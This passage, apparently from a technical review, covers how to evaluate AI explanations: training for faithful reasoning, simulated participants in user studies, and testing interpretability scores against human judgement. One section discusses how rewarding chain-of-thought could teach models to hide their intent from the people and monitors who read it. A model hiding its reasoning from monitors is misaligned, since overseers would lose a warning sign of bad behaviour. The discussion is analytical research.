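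This shows that GPT-4 could replace one of those annotators, but unlike ordinary readers, they had passed an exam and were told to judge strictly what the explanation implied. A loan officer with a queue of applicants may skim the text or miss the one sentence stating that the model followed the manager. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that participants who could simply accept a recommendation did the same.

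The lender could check the inference directly by having officers read reasoning from before and after training and predict the model's verdict on a second application, while a comparison group sees only the first verdict. If training raised the share of correct predictions from 50% to 85%, about the gain that the simulated reader showed for cues, around 25 answers for each version would give 80% power, and the lender could collect them in an afternoon. A rise from 70% to 72%, like the gain on general questions, would take about 8,100 answers for each version. Both figures assume independent answers, so the lender would need more if each officer gave several.

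### Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful

Even if officers find the reasoning easy to follow, it may not be what determined the verdict. Suppose the lender's model refuses applicants from certain postcodes but always writes that their debts are too high. Its explanation is readable but unfaithful. A printout of the model's billions of weights would be faithful, since the weights determine every verdict, but an officer couldn't understand it.

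The three recent training methods reward different mixtures of these qualities. The prover-verifier game rewards solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues state that this ignores how the prover arrived at its solutions, and they treat legibility as separate from an account of the model's reasoning. REMUL rewards reasoning that leads others to the same answer, but a well-argued justification that doesn't reflect the model's actual reasoning could also do this. Counterfactual Simulation Training comes closest to rewarding faithfulness, because it compares the text with what the model does when the input changes. For example, if changing the postcode changes the model's verdict, an explanation that cites only debts will fail to predict the change.

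But it fails only if the training questions vary the postcode. A reader can also predict correctly for the wrong reason, as the safety driver did with the cyclist.

The fourth row of REMUL's table shows that a single measure of faithfulness can mislead. Training a model directly to mention hints raised one such measure by more than 12 points, but the model then needed *less* of its reasoning to reach an answer. It had learned to mention hints without relying more on its reasoning in general. Counterfactual Simulation Training is less exposed to this problem because it also penalises reasoning that attributes the answer to a cue that had no effect. But Hase and Potts report mostly measures close to the one they trained on, so a lender who uses the method should add at least one test not used in the reward.

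### Whether to reward the reasoning at all

Some developers think that a model's reasoning should have no effect on its reward. People and automated monitors read the reasoning to catch a model that is about to do something it shouldn't, and it is useful evidence partly because nobody has trained it to look good. Once a grader's opinion of it affects the reward, training favours whatever reasoning the grader likes, so the reasoning can look better while the behaviour stays the same. Developers might then lose a warning sign without noticing.

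Kirchner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that any optimisation pressure on the chain of thought might limit the model's performance and make it more likely to hide its intent. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is not to show graders the chain of thought.

Neither Hase and Potts nor Sivakumaran and colleagues answer the objection in their papers. Hase and Potts could best reply that their reward doesn't favour innocent-looking text. Reasoning that openly reports following a manager's hint gets the same reward as reasoning that correctly reports ignoring it, and the reward penalises hiding the hint's influence. A grader that scored the reasoning for good conduct would favour innocent-looking text. Their results support this reply for cues, since the trained models reported influences that they had previously left out.

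Training changes all of a model's reasoning, but the reward covers only the influences that the questions vary. The lack of improvement on dissuading cues shows how narrow the benefit can be. Nobody has shown that reasoning about other matters stays as informative as it was, which is the critics' main worry.

The reward can also change the behaviour the text is meant to describe. Reasoning can be actively helpful only when the comparison reader is wrong, which mostly happens when a cue has changed the answer. Giving those cases extra weight also rewards following the cue. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 can make models follow cues more often, and they chose 5 because it kept that rate roughly constant in large models. A lender who raised the weight to get more candid explanations could end up with a model that defers to the branch manager more often.

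Kirchner and colleagues suggest a way to avoid most of the conflict. One model reasons freely and is rewarded only for its answers, and a second model rewrites that reasoning for people. Graders and simulated readers judge only the rewritten version. This might also reduce the legibility tax, because the first model wouldn't have to reason in sentences that a weaker model can follow. The lender's officers would read the rewritten version, and anyone investigating a suspicious verdict could check the first model's original reasoning.

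The second model could still produce a neat account that leaves out the postcode. The lender could train it with the same counterfactual test, rewarding the text when it lets a reader predict the first model's decision on a changed application. Kirchner and colleagues leave the translation step to future work, and Hase and Potts tested their reward only on the reasoning itself, so we don't know how much of the 35-point gain would remain with a separate text.

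## Simulated participants in place of people when comparing explanations

Once a lender has trained its model, it still has to choose how to explain the verdicts to loan officers. Suppose it has eight candidates, such as a list of the most important features, two similar past applicants, or a sentence about what would have changed the verdict. It can afford to test three of them with officers. Simulated participants can help it choose which three:

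1. Write down what a participant in the user study would see and the question they would answer.
2. Give this material to simulated participants, once with each explanation and once with none.
3. Score their answers as if they came from people, and rank the explanations.
4. Run the real user study with only the best few.

Simulated readers can also supply a reward during training, but then people may not notice their mistakes. Here officers still test the shortlist, so the main risk is that it leaves out the best explanation.

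### Training an agent for one task

An early version of this idea, SimEvals, doesn't need a language model. Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested GPT-4's explanations) train a small machine-learning model, the agent, for each explanation they compare. The agent receives what a participant would see and learns from examples with known answers, much as people learn from practice questions. Its accuracy on new cases shows whether the explanation contains the information the task requires.

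In one task, the agent saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and had to decide whether a longer version would cost more. In another, it had to detect whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which some people's real ages had been replaced with the average age. Chen and colleagues then gave both tasks to online workers, with 80 workers per task and 20 per explanation. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it. The table shows the share of correct answers. LIME and SHAP both score how much each feature mattered for a prediction.

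| Explanation | Furniture: agent | Furniture: people | Faulty data: agent | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agent found the large differences between explanations. Only LIME helped people with furniture, while only SHAP and the additive model helped with faulty data. A SHAP score measures how much an item's length contributed to the price, not whether a longer item would cost more. The agent's results also matched an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, in which people predicted a model's output best with LIME.

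When differences were small, the agent's ranking could differ from people's. On the furniture task, the agent ranked SHAP above the additive model and both above no explanation, but people scored highest with no explanation and lowest with SHAP. None of these human differences was statistically significant, so the agent's order might be right or wrong. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on statistically significant differences between agents.

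The agent was also far more accurate than people given even the best explanation. In pilots, people struggled when furniture had three or more measurements, so the main study used two. An agent can handle many more. Its score also doesn't depend on whether an explanation is faithful to the model, only on whether it helps to predict the answer. A low score is therefore a fairly good reason to drop an explanation, because the information probably isn't there. People may not manage to use information that the agent can, so a high score is a weaker reason to keep one.

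The method can also settle other details of a study. The agent detected the faulty data 63% of the time with SHAP scores for a single case, and almost always with scores for 100 cases. Chen and colleagues therefore showed people scatter plots that summarised 1,000 cases. If they had shown ten cases, they might have wrongly concluded that people can't use SHAP for this task.

### Language models that take the study

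Researchers have to train a new SimEvals agent for every task and explanation, but a language model can read the study's instructions and answer straight away. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a study by Celar and Byrne. Participants saw an app's verdicts on whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The explanations either named a cause of the verdict or described what would have changed it.

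The original study had nine statistical results, three each for rated helpfulness, correct predictions and confidence. The best two language models matched six of them. They did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Averaging repeated runs improved agreement with people in 11 of 14 comparisons and never reduced it. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters agreed with people more than the one with 70 billion, so a larger model wasn't always better.

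Matching six out of nine results is weak evidence. Someone guessing by coin toss would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and the best of seven such guessers would usually match that many. The researchers' criterion was somewhat stricter than a coin toss, because the averages also had to point the same way, but one study with nine related results can't show much.

Kenny and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly, with 14 language models and adaptations of five published studies. They asked each model to pretend to be a participant and gave it the task with one of the explanations. They then compared the order of the models' average results with the order in the published study, using Spearman's rank correlation,

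$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of explanations and $d$ is the difference between an explanation's two positions. Identical orders give 1, reversed ones give −1 and unrelated ones give 0 on average.

| Task | Compared | Average correlation | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the chance of seeing a recommended film | 6 conditions | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
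| Learn a rule from examples and apply it | 3 conditions | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Judge someone's income with an AI's advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Improve a diabetes model's training data | 3 conditions | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Rate plans for getting a loan approved | 200 plans | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.67. Model averages ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini, with the newer GPT-5.5 at 0.71. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly on learning a rule and judging incomes but scored −0.50 on improving training data, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with GPT models and the larger Qwen models, and recommend trying several model families where possible.

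### When the order survives

Simulated participants can score much higher or lower than people and still put explanations in the right order. Let $\mu_H$ be people's average score with an explanation and $\mu_M$ the language model's, and write the difference as an error:

$$\mu_M = \mu_H + \epsilon.$$

If the error is the same for every explanation, it moves all the scores together and the order stays the same. Kenny and colleagues show that the order of explanations $i$ and $j$ is safe whenever the difference between their errors is smaller than the human gap:

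$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_{H,i} - \mu_{H,j}|.$$

In the study where people learned a rule, participants answered 63.6% of the test questions correctly when they saw counterfactual examples, 61.4% when they saw causal explanations, and 59.0% when they saw no explanation. The errors in this table are invented.

| Explanation | People | Error | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6 | +10 | 73.6 |
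| Causal | 61.4 | +13 | 74.4 |
| None | 59.0 | +11 | 70.0 |

Causal explanations now rank first, because the errors for the top two explanations differ by 3 points, more than the 2.2-point gap between their scores with people. Causal explanations still beat no explanation, because those errors differ by 2 points and the human gap is 2.4. If every error had been +10, the order would have stayed the same, although every score would have been as far from people's as the counterfactual score is here.

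The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the error were +13 with causal explanations and +5 with no explanation, the errors would differ by 8 points, but they would widen the human gap instead of reversing it.

A lender can't check the condition directly without knowing people's scores, and then it wouldn't need simulated ones. But if two errors never differ by more than 3 points, a version that leads another by more than 3 points in simulation must also do better with people. In the example, the lender would keep both the causal and the counterfactual explanation, which are 0.8 points apart, and drop the version without an explanation, which trails by 4.4. The best version would then be among those the officers test. The lender could estimate the margin by running simulated participants through a user study it has already done with officers and seeing how much the errors differ.

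Larger human gaps should therefore be easier to reproduce, and Kenny and colleagues found some support for this. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, the size of the human gap had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the share of language models that ordered the pair correctly. The pairs overlap, so they amount to fewer than 26 separate tests. Large gaps are also the ones a small user study can find. Simulated participants are thus most useful when the lender has many candidates, and much less useful when it is choosing between two good ones.

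Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 simulated responses. On average, the models reproduced 93.4% of the comparisons from their own full set of responses with 100 responses and 96.7% with 300, though some models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, needed many more. These percentages measure how closely a smaller sample matches the model's own full results, not how closely it matches people's. In the example with invented errors, a million responses would only make it more certain that the simulated responses rank causal explanations first.

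### Lucky orders and lost materials

Three of the five studies rank only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a random order matches the human one perfectly one time in six and has a correlation of 0.5 or better with it half the time. A correlation of 0.5 means two adjacent conditions are swapped. The lender still picks the right winner if the bottom two are swapped, but picks the wrong one if the top two are. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5 on judging incomes, and the score alone doesn't show which pair they swapped.

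Even so, the 14 models did better than chance on these three studies. They matched the human order perfectly in 18 of 42 attempts, while random orders would have matched in about 7. The models probably share many of their mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than 42 independent tests would be. GPT-5 mini matched all three orders. A single random guesser would do this once in 216 tries, but at least one of 14 random guessers would do it about 6% of the time.

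The film study is more informative because it has six conditions. One explanation did much worse with people than the others, which were within about a third of a point of each other on a seven-point scale. A model that recognised only the worst one and ordered the rest at random would score about 0.43 on average. The actual average of 0.76 suggests the models also got some of the remaining order right.

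The narrow interval around 0.65 covers only the variation in the language models' answers. It treats the human orderings of the explanations as exact, although they also come from samples of people. Detecting a 2.2-point gap between the top two explanations in the rule-learning study with 80% power would take about 7,600 independent answers per explanation. The interval also can't show how well the models would do on a sixth study.

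Kenny and colleagues had to rebuild much of the material. The original film study tested 21 explanations, but its materials are lost, so they used the six that the published paper describes well enough. For the loan study, which had Japanese participants, they generated new plans from German credit data, so they couldn't compare the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans. Instead, they measured whether models were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. People's willingness was only moderately related to the size of the change, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 isn't necessarily more like people than one with 0.50.

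The task of improving a diabetes model was a poor test for another reason. Each attempt was scored on 116 patients, and in a sample of 420 attempts, almost half of the improvements were a single additional correct prediction. Differences that small make it hard to tell which dashboard helped.

Published results may also be in the language models' training data. Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the ratings from the film study, and its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21). For the rule-learning task, they replaced a well-known formula for blood alcohol with an invented rule and unnamed features. These checks are sensible, but a model could still have learned a famous study's conclusion without being able to reproduce its numbers. Simulating a study before its results are published would be a more convincing test.

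Finally, 100 responses from one language model are not like 100 people. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within a person} + \text{variance between people}.$$

Repeated answers from a language model vary because it picks its words partly at random, and this variation may not reproduce the differences between people. Suppose half of the officers rate an explanation 2 out of 7 and the other half rate it 6. A language model that always answers 4 gets the average right but hides that no officer finds the explanation middling. So the lender shouldn't use the spread of simulated answers to calculate how many officers it needs.

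### Simulated customers and real ones

Research on customer service shows how far simulated people can differ from real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human customers who asked an AI agent, always GPT-4o, to change or return orders. About 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of the 18 tasks. The researchers had sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers.

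The agent's success rate depended on which language model played the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues used a calibration error,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|,$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, or 25.9 on average. Over all six levels, the error for Americans was 15.1 points.

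Part of this error probably arises because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five runs of each with simulated customers. If a task's true success rate is 20%, all five runs will fail about a third of the time, and the task will count as impossible. A second batch of simulated customers would then also do better than the first. The success rates on the two levels above are at least in the right order, which fits the finding that simulations preserve rankings better than exact scores.

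Differences between groups of people don't have this problem. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. Among participants under 35, simulated customers matched Indians as poorly as they matched speakers of African American Vernacular English. If simulated participants also match some groups worse than others when comparing explanations, they could pick a good explanation for some of the lender's staff and a bad one for others.

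Conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. With people, the customer alone was at fault in 62% and the agent alone in 24%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40% and 49%. Simulated customers were about twice as likely as people to use polite phrases or ask a question in a given turn, and they probably followed their instructions more exactly. Simulated loan officers might likewise read more carefully than real ones.

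This study used one agent and one kind of task. It didn't involve explanations or test whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly, so it doesn't refute the rankings found by Kenny and colleagues. It is still a reason to be cautious about relying on simulated scores and failures.

### Drawing up the shortlist

The evidence best supports using simulated participants for screening. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied this stage directly in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*. They generated 18 kinds of explanation for film recommendations, had 14 language models rate them on six qualities such as transparency and persuasiveness, and compared the ratings with those of 216 people, who rated some of the explanations. The models agreed moderately with people on rankings but poorly on the actual ratings. Agreement also depended on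 the question and the size of the model, so Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using larger models and testing each question beforehand.

They also found that neither people nor language models reliably noticed false explanations. In one prompt, they asked for a text that would make the recommender more transparent but supplied only the film's title. The lender should therefore check whether its eight explanations are faithful before ranking them.

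The lender then has to choose the task. Measures of understanding, preference and real decisions can give different results even when the participants are people, so the simulated participants should do what the officers will do, such as deciding on applications when some of the model's verdicts are wrong. The lender could collect 100 responses per explanation from each of three language models and keep every explanation that comes close to the top with at least one of them. If the results from the three models disagree completely, the lender has no reason to drop any explanation.

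Suppose the screening leaves three of the eight explanations. With 392 people per explanation, enough to detect a 3-second difference in reading time, testing three takes 1,176 people, while testing all eight would take 3,136. The lender could also test one of the rejected explanations, chosen at random, on another 392 people. If officers do as well with it as with the shortlist, the screening has probably rejected other good explanations too. A lender with only a few dozen officers could run the same check on a smaller scale by having each officer try all four explanations.

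Simulated participants are also useful for rehearsing a study. They can reveal that the instructions leave out something essential, or that the task is too easy for any explanation to improve the results. Kenny and colleagues had the second problem when they adapted a task about guessing people's professions from short biographies. The language models did so well unaided that explanations could improve their results only a little. But a task that is easy for language models may still be hard for people, so the lender should check with a few officers before changing it.

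The evidence doesn't support using simulated participants to choose between two explanations with similar scores, to predict how many mistakes officers will make or how confident they will feel, or to replace the final test on officers. Simulated participants also can't show which problems real users will have. In Maiorano (2026), *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, simulated complaints about apps overlapped little with those in public reviews.

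## Testing a computed score against human judgement

If a surrogate is wrong about one kind of model, a search that relies on it repeats the mistake thousands of times. Suppose the lender has fitted a score to loan officers' reading times for some decision trees. Before training against this score, it needs to check how closely the score matches the officers' reading times. After training, it needs to check whether officers read the new trees faster. The same checks work for a proxy such as size or for a simulated reader.

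### The test in five steps

1. **Collect human judgements on models that training produced.** The lender runs its algorithm once as a trial and picks trees with good, middling and poor scores. Random trees are a worse choice because they may look nothing like those the algorithm finds, which was a weakness of the 2020 survey about formulas.
2. **Compare the rankings.** Officers read trees that the lender did not use to fit the score, and the lender compares their order with the score's. It also ranks the trees by a plain count of questions. If the count does as well, the survey was unnecessary.
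3. **Repeat the comparison with a second task and a second group of users.** A score that predicts how fast officers simulate a tree may not predict how many bad loans they catch, or how well a branch manager copes with the tree.
4. **Train against the score.** The lender also trains a comparison model without it, to about the same accuracy.
5. **Ask people again.** New officers use both models without knowing which is which.

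Researchers often skip the last step, as Virgolin and colleagues did with their survey score and Hase and Potts did with their simulated readers.

The human test also needs checking, because people can score well without understanding the model. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found this problem in a common test of vision models. The test is meant to measure whether people understand a feature, a part of the model's internal activity that responds to certain visual content. Participants see images that activate the feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly.

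Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the feature. People were still right 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, rather than the expected 50%, probably because the weakly activating images let them rule out one answer. An earlier study had ranked ResNet-50 first, at 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from these baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, by about 26 points to 23. Anyone who had tuned a surrogate to match the original scores would have tuned it to the wrong ranking. The lender can run a similar check by asking a few officers to guess verdicts from the applicants' figures alone, without the tree.

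### How good the score has to be

Put the surrogate's scores and people's scores on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and higher scores for better models. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, a model's expected human score is $r$ times its surrogate score. The best of 500 models by the surrogate is on average 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it gains

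$$3.04\,r$$

standard deviations on the human scale.

The alternative is to skip the surrogate and have people test ten random models. If their measurements are perfect, the best of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The surrogate therefore does better when

$$r > \frac{1.54}{3.04} \approx 0.51.$$

With a correlation of 0.51, the surrogate ranks two randomly chosen models in the same order as people do about 67% of the time (in general, $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$). That is not a demanding standard, since random guessing would match people's order 50% of the time.

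The lender can also combine the two methods by using the surrogate to shortlist ten of the 500 trees and having officers choose among those. The table gives the approximate gain from each method in standard deviations, again assuming perfect human measurements.

| Correlation $r$ | Surrogate picks one of 500 | People test ten random models | Surrogate shortlists ten, people pick one |
|---|---|---|---|
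| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

A surrogate score with a correlation of 0.3 with human judgement is too weak to choose the final tree, but it makes the same ten user studies much more productive.

Real measurements contain noise. Suppose the trees' true reading times have a standard deviation of 3 seconds and the same eight officers read every tree. If one person's times have a standard deviation of 15 seconds and correlate at 0.8 between trees, the officers' average for a tree is typically off by

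$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-0.8) \times 15^2}{8}} \approx 2.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

The measured averages then correlate with the true times at $3/\sqrt{3^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 0.78$. Testing ten random trees gains only $0.78 \times 1.54 \approx 1.2$, and a correlation of 0.40 is enough for the surrogate to match it. But the noise also lowers the surrogate's measured correlation. If its true correlation is 0.6, the lender will measure about $0.6 \times 0.78 \approx 0.47$.

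Estimating $r$ also takes a fair number of models. If the lender finds a correlation of 0.7 across 20 trees, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether the surrogate beats ten random picks. With 45 trees, the lower end just reaches 0.51. More officers per tree would reduce the noise in each tree's time but would not make up for having too few trees.

### Why the correlation can fail among the winners

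The figure of 3.04 applies only if the correlation holds for the most extreme models, because optimisation selects those models. A typical validation study includes few or none of them.

Ten of the lender's 500 trees might pack several conditions into each question, such as "Is the applicant self-employed, or under 25 with a missed payment?" The score counts only the questions, so it would rate these trees 3 standard deviations too high, although officers would find them no easier than other trees. If the score's correlation with officers' times were 0.6 among the other 490 trees, adding these 10 would lower it only to about 0.55, and a sample of 50 trees would contain about one of them, so the lender would probably not notice the problem.

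Yet one of these 10 trees almost always gets the highest score, so a surrogate that is accurate for nearly all models can still be inaccurate for the one it selects. The expected gain falls from $3.04 \times 0.6 \approx 1.8$ standard deviations to about 0.9, which is worse than testing 10 random trees.

This problem is worse when training a model than when choosing one from a fixed set. Once genetic programming has found a tree with packed questions, it will copy that tree and combine it with others, and soon most of the population may look like it. Gradient descent can likewise move a model into a region where nobody has compared the score with people's judgements.

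The surrogate is also less useful for ranking the finalists, even when it works as intended. A correlation of 0.6 across all models falls to about 0.3 among the top tenth by surrogate score, because those models differ little in that score. The lender should therefore let officers make the final choice, and a low correlation among the finalists should not be taken to mean that the surrogate was useless for finding them.

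### Topic models and the search for coherence

Researchers have been comparing computed scores with human judgement for longer on topic models than on most other models. A topic model looks for themes in a large collection of documents and shows each theme as a list of words. For example, given complaint letters to a lender, it might produce a topic with the words "fee", "charge", "late", "payment" and "overdraft". A topic is interpretable, or coherent, if a reader can tell what it is about.

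Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the words in documents it was not trained on. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, checked this measure with a word-intrusion test. A participant sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word improbable in this topic but common in another. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone can pick out "apple". If the topic makes no sense, people can only guess, and are right about one time in six.

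Chang and colleagues trained three types of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. Eight online workers did each task. The correlated topic model generally had the best held-out likelihood, but people did worst at spotting the words that didn't belong in its topics. A researcher who chose by likelihood would usually have picked the type of model that people understood least.

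Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, looked for an automatic replacement for the workers. One of the measures they tested, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), later became the standard score for topic models. For two words $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{NPMI}(a, b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a, b)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of short stretches of text that contain $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. These shares come from a large reference collection, such as all of Wikipedia. The value is 0 if the two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its most probable words.

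When scores were averaged over all of a model's topics, NPMI correlated with workers' ratings at 0.90 for the Wikipedia models and 0.98 for the news models. An automated version of the intrusion test predicted the workers' success about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91. For single topics, however, its correlation was only about 0.6. Noise in the human scores explains part of the drop, since the scores of two groups of workers correlated at only about 0.75 on single topics. Without that noise, the automated test's correlation would have been about 0.7.

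The high correlations for whole models come from nine models per collection (three types, each in three sizes). With nine independent models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 0.98. Averaging over 50 or more topics removes only random errors. If a score overrates every topic from a new type of model, the average is just as wrong. Lau and colleagues' data contained only the three types from 2009.

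By then, researchers had started to build coherence into training. Lau and colleagues describe a 2011 method by Mimno and colleagues, in which assigning a word to a topic also changes the counts of other words that often occur with it. The resulting topics scored higher than the standard model's on a coherence measure that was also based on how often words occur together. This shows that training can raise the score, but people still have to judge whether the topics make more sense.

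### Topics that scored well and read badly

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed more coherent topics than earlier models. None had asked people to judge the topics, and most relied on NPMI. The only evidence that NPMI matched human judgement came from older kinds of model.

Hoyle and colleagues then compared one classical model with two neural ones, again on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They trained each type with 164 random combinations of settings, excluded versions with very repetitive topics, and kept the one with the highest NPMI. This was the kind of optimisation that researchers were using in practice. At least 15 workers per topic either looked for an intruder or rated how related the words were on a three-point scale. Hoyle and colleagues calculated that the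 eight workers in the 2009 study had been too few.

D-VAE, a neural model, had clearly the best NPMI score, and the classical model came second. Human judgements produced no clear winner, because D-VAE did better in the intrusion test but the classical model got better ratings. All the average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. Across individual topics, NPMI's correlation with human judgements was between 0.27 and 0.48 for the larger reference collections, below the 0.51 that a surrogate needs to beat ten perfect measurements.

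Hoyle and colleagues tested how often the score would mislead someone comparing models by repeatedly drawing two random sets of 50 topics and treating them as the output of two models. Of the significant differences in NPMI, 31 to 48% corresponded to no real difference in people's judgements. The best alternative score still produced about 20% false alarms.

One reason is that NPMI favours rare words. Suppose two words each occur in 1% of the stretches of text and, whenever one occurs, the other does too half the time. Their NPMI is

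$$\frac{\log(0.005 / 0.0001)}{-\log 0.005} \approx 0.74.$$

If two rarer words each occur in 0.01% of the stretches and appear together in the same share of their occurrences, their NPMI is 0.86. A reader would see no stronger link between the words, but a topic made of such words scores higher. Workers said they knew the words in over 90% of cases for the classical model and the other neural model, but in only 70% for D-VAE.

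Two of the topics show how much the score could differ from readers' judgements. One began "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr", abbreviations that appear together in company results, and had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of 1.6. The other, "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients", had an NPMI of only 0.13 but a rating of 2.8, and 96% of workers found the intruder.

A second reason may be that many neural topic models represent words by lists of numbers learned from which words appear near each other. Hoyle and colleagues point out that these lists hold much the same information as NPMI, so a neural model can reach a high NPMI without describing the documents better. They also warn against extrapolating from Lau and colleagues' study, since an earlier neural model had much higher scores than any in that study, and nobody had checked whether a higher NPMI still meant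 a clearer topic at such high scores.

Some of the disagreement came from the human tests. One topic contained "bedroom", "room", "bath", "taxes", "market" and "broker", and only 23% of workers found its intruder. The words come from property listings, as someone who studied the newspaper would probably recognise. Leaving out workers who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's results, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models. This is another reason for the lender to test a score on its own staff, because a topic about arrears and forbearance might mean much more to a loan officer than to an online worker.

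### A language model as the judge of topics

The tests so far asked only about lists of words. Researchers who use topic models also read documents, decide what each topic is about and then count how many documents belong to it. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, built a test around this work:

1. An annotator reads 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and writes a label for it.
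2. The annotator rates how well seven other documents fit the label, from 1 to 5.
3. The annotator ranks the same documents by how representative they are.

A topic scores well if the topic model orders the seven documents as people do. Kendall's $\tau$ measures this agreement as the share of document pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A $\tau$ of 0.5 means 75% of the pairs are in the same order.

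They tested eight topics from each of three models, on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of bills in the US Congress, with at least four annotators per topic. To check whether the task itself was clear, they also built six groups of documents from Wikipedia's own categories, which should be easy to label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, annotators' agreement on these groups was 0.80 for the ratings and 0.86 for the rankings. Average agreement on the models' topics was between 0.31 and 0.74, so the low values probably reflect muddled topics more than a confusing task. People's judgements again matched the classical model better than the two newer ones.

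Six language models then acted as simulated readers and did the same task. The larger ones judged single documents about as people did. The best could replace a randomly chosen annotator, according to a statistical test that gave the models a small allowance in their favour.

Whether the automatic scores rank the *topics* as people do matters more for choosing a model. The table gives $\tau$ between the automatic and human rankings of the topics for some of the scores. Its last row compares one annotator with the average of the others.

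| Ranking of topics by | Wikipedia, from ratings | Bills, from ratings | Wikipedia, from rankings | Bills, from rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One annotator | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The correlation of 0.51 that a surrogate needs corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.34. Qwen-2.5-72B exceeds this on Wikipedia but not on the bills, while NPMI is no better than chance anywhere. But these values are uncertain by 0.1 to 0.2, and each topic's score depends on only seven documents. On the bills, one annotator barely reproduces the others' ranking, so matching an annotator there is a low standard.

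The results were weaker on the bills than on Wikipedia, which illustrates why a score needs a second test. The researchers had adjusted their prompts using pilot answers about Wikipedia, and they mention this and the bills' specialised subject as possible reasons. A lender that tuned a simulated reader on personal loans could see a similar drop on business loans.

Hoyle and colleagues point out that their simulated reader also has the weakness of replacing only a single annotator. Disagreement between people is one of the best signs that a topic is poor, and one reader's answers can't show it. They used the simulated reader to judge finished topic models. If researchers started using it to select models, as they did with NPMI, they would need to test the topics on people again, because the selection could favour topics that suit a language model rather than people.

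### SemanticLens and the clarity of neurons

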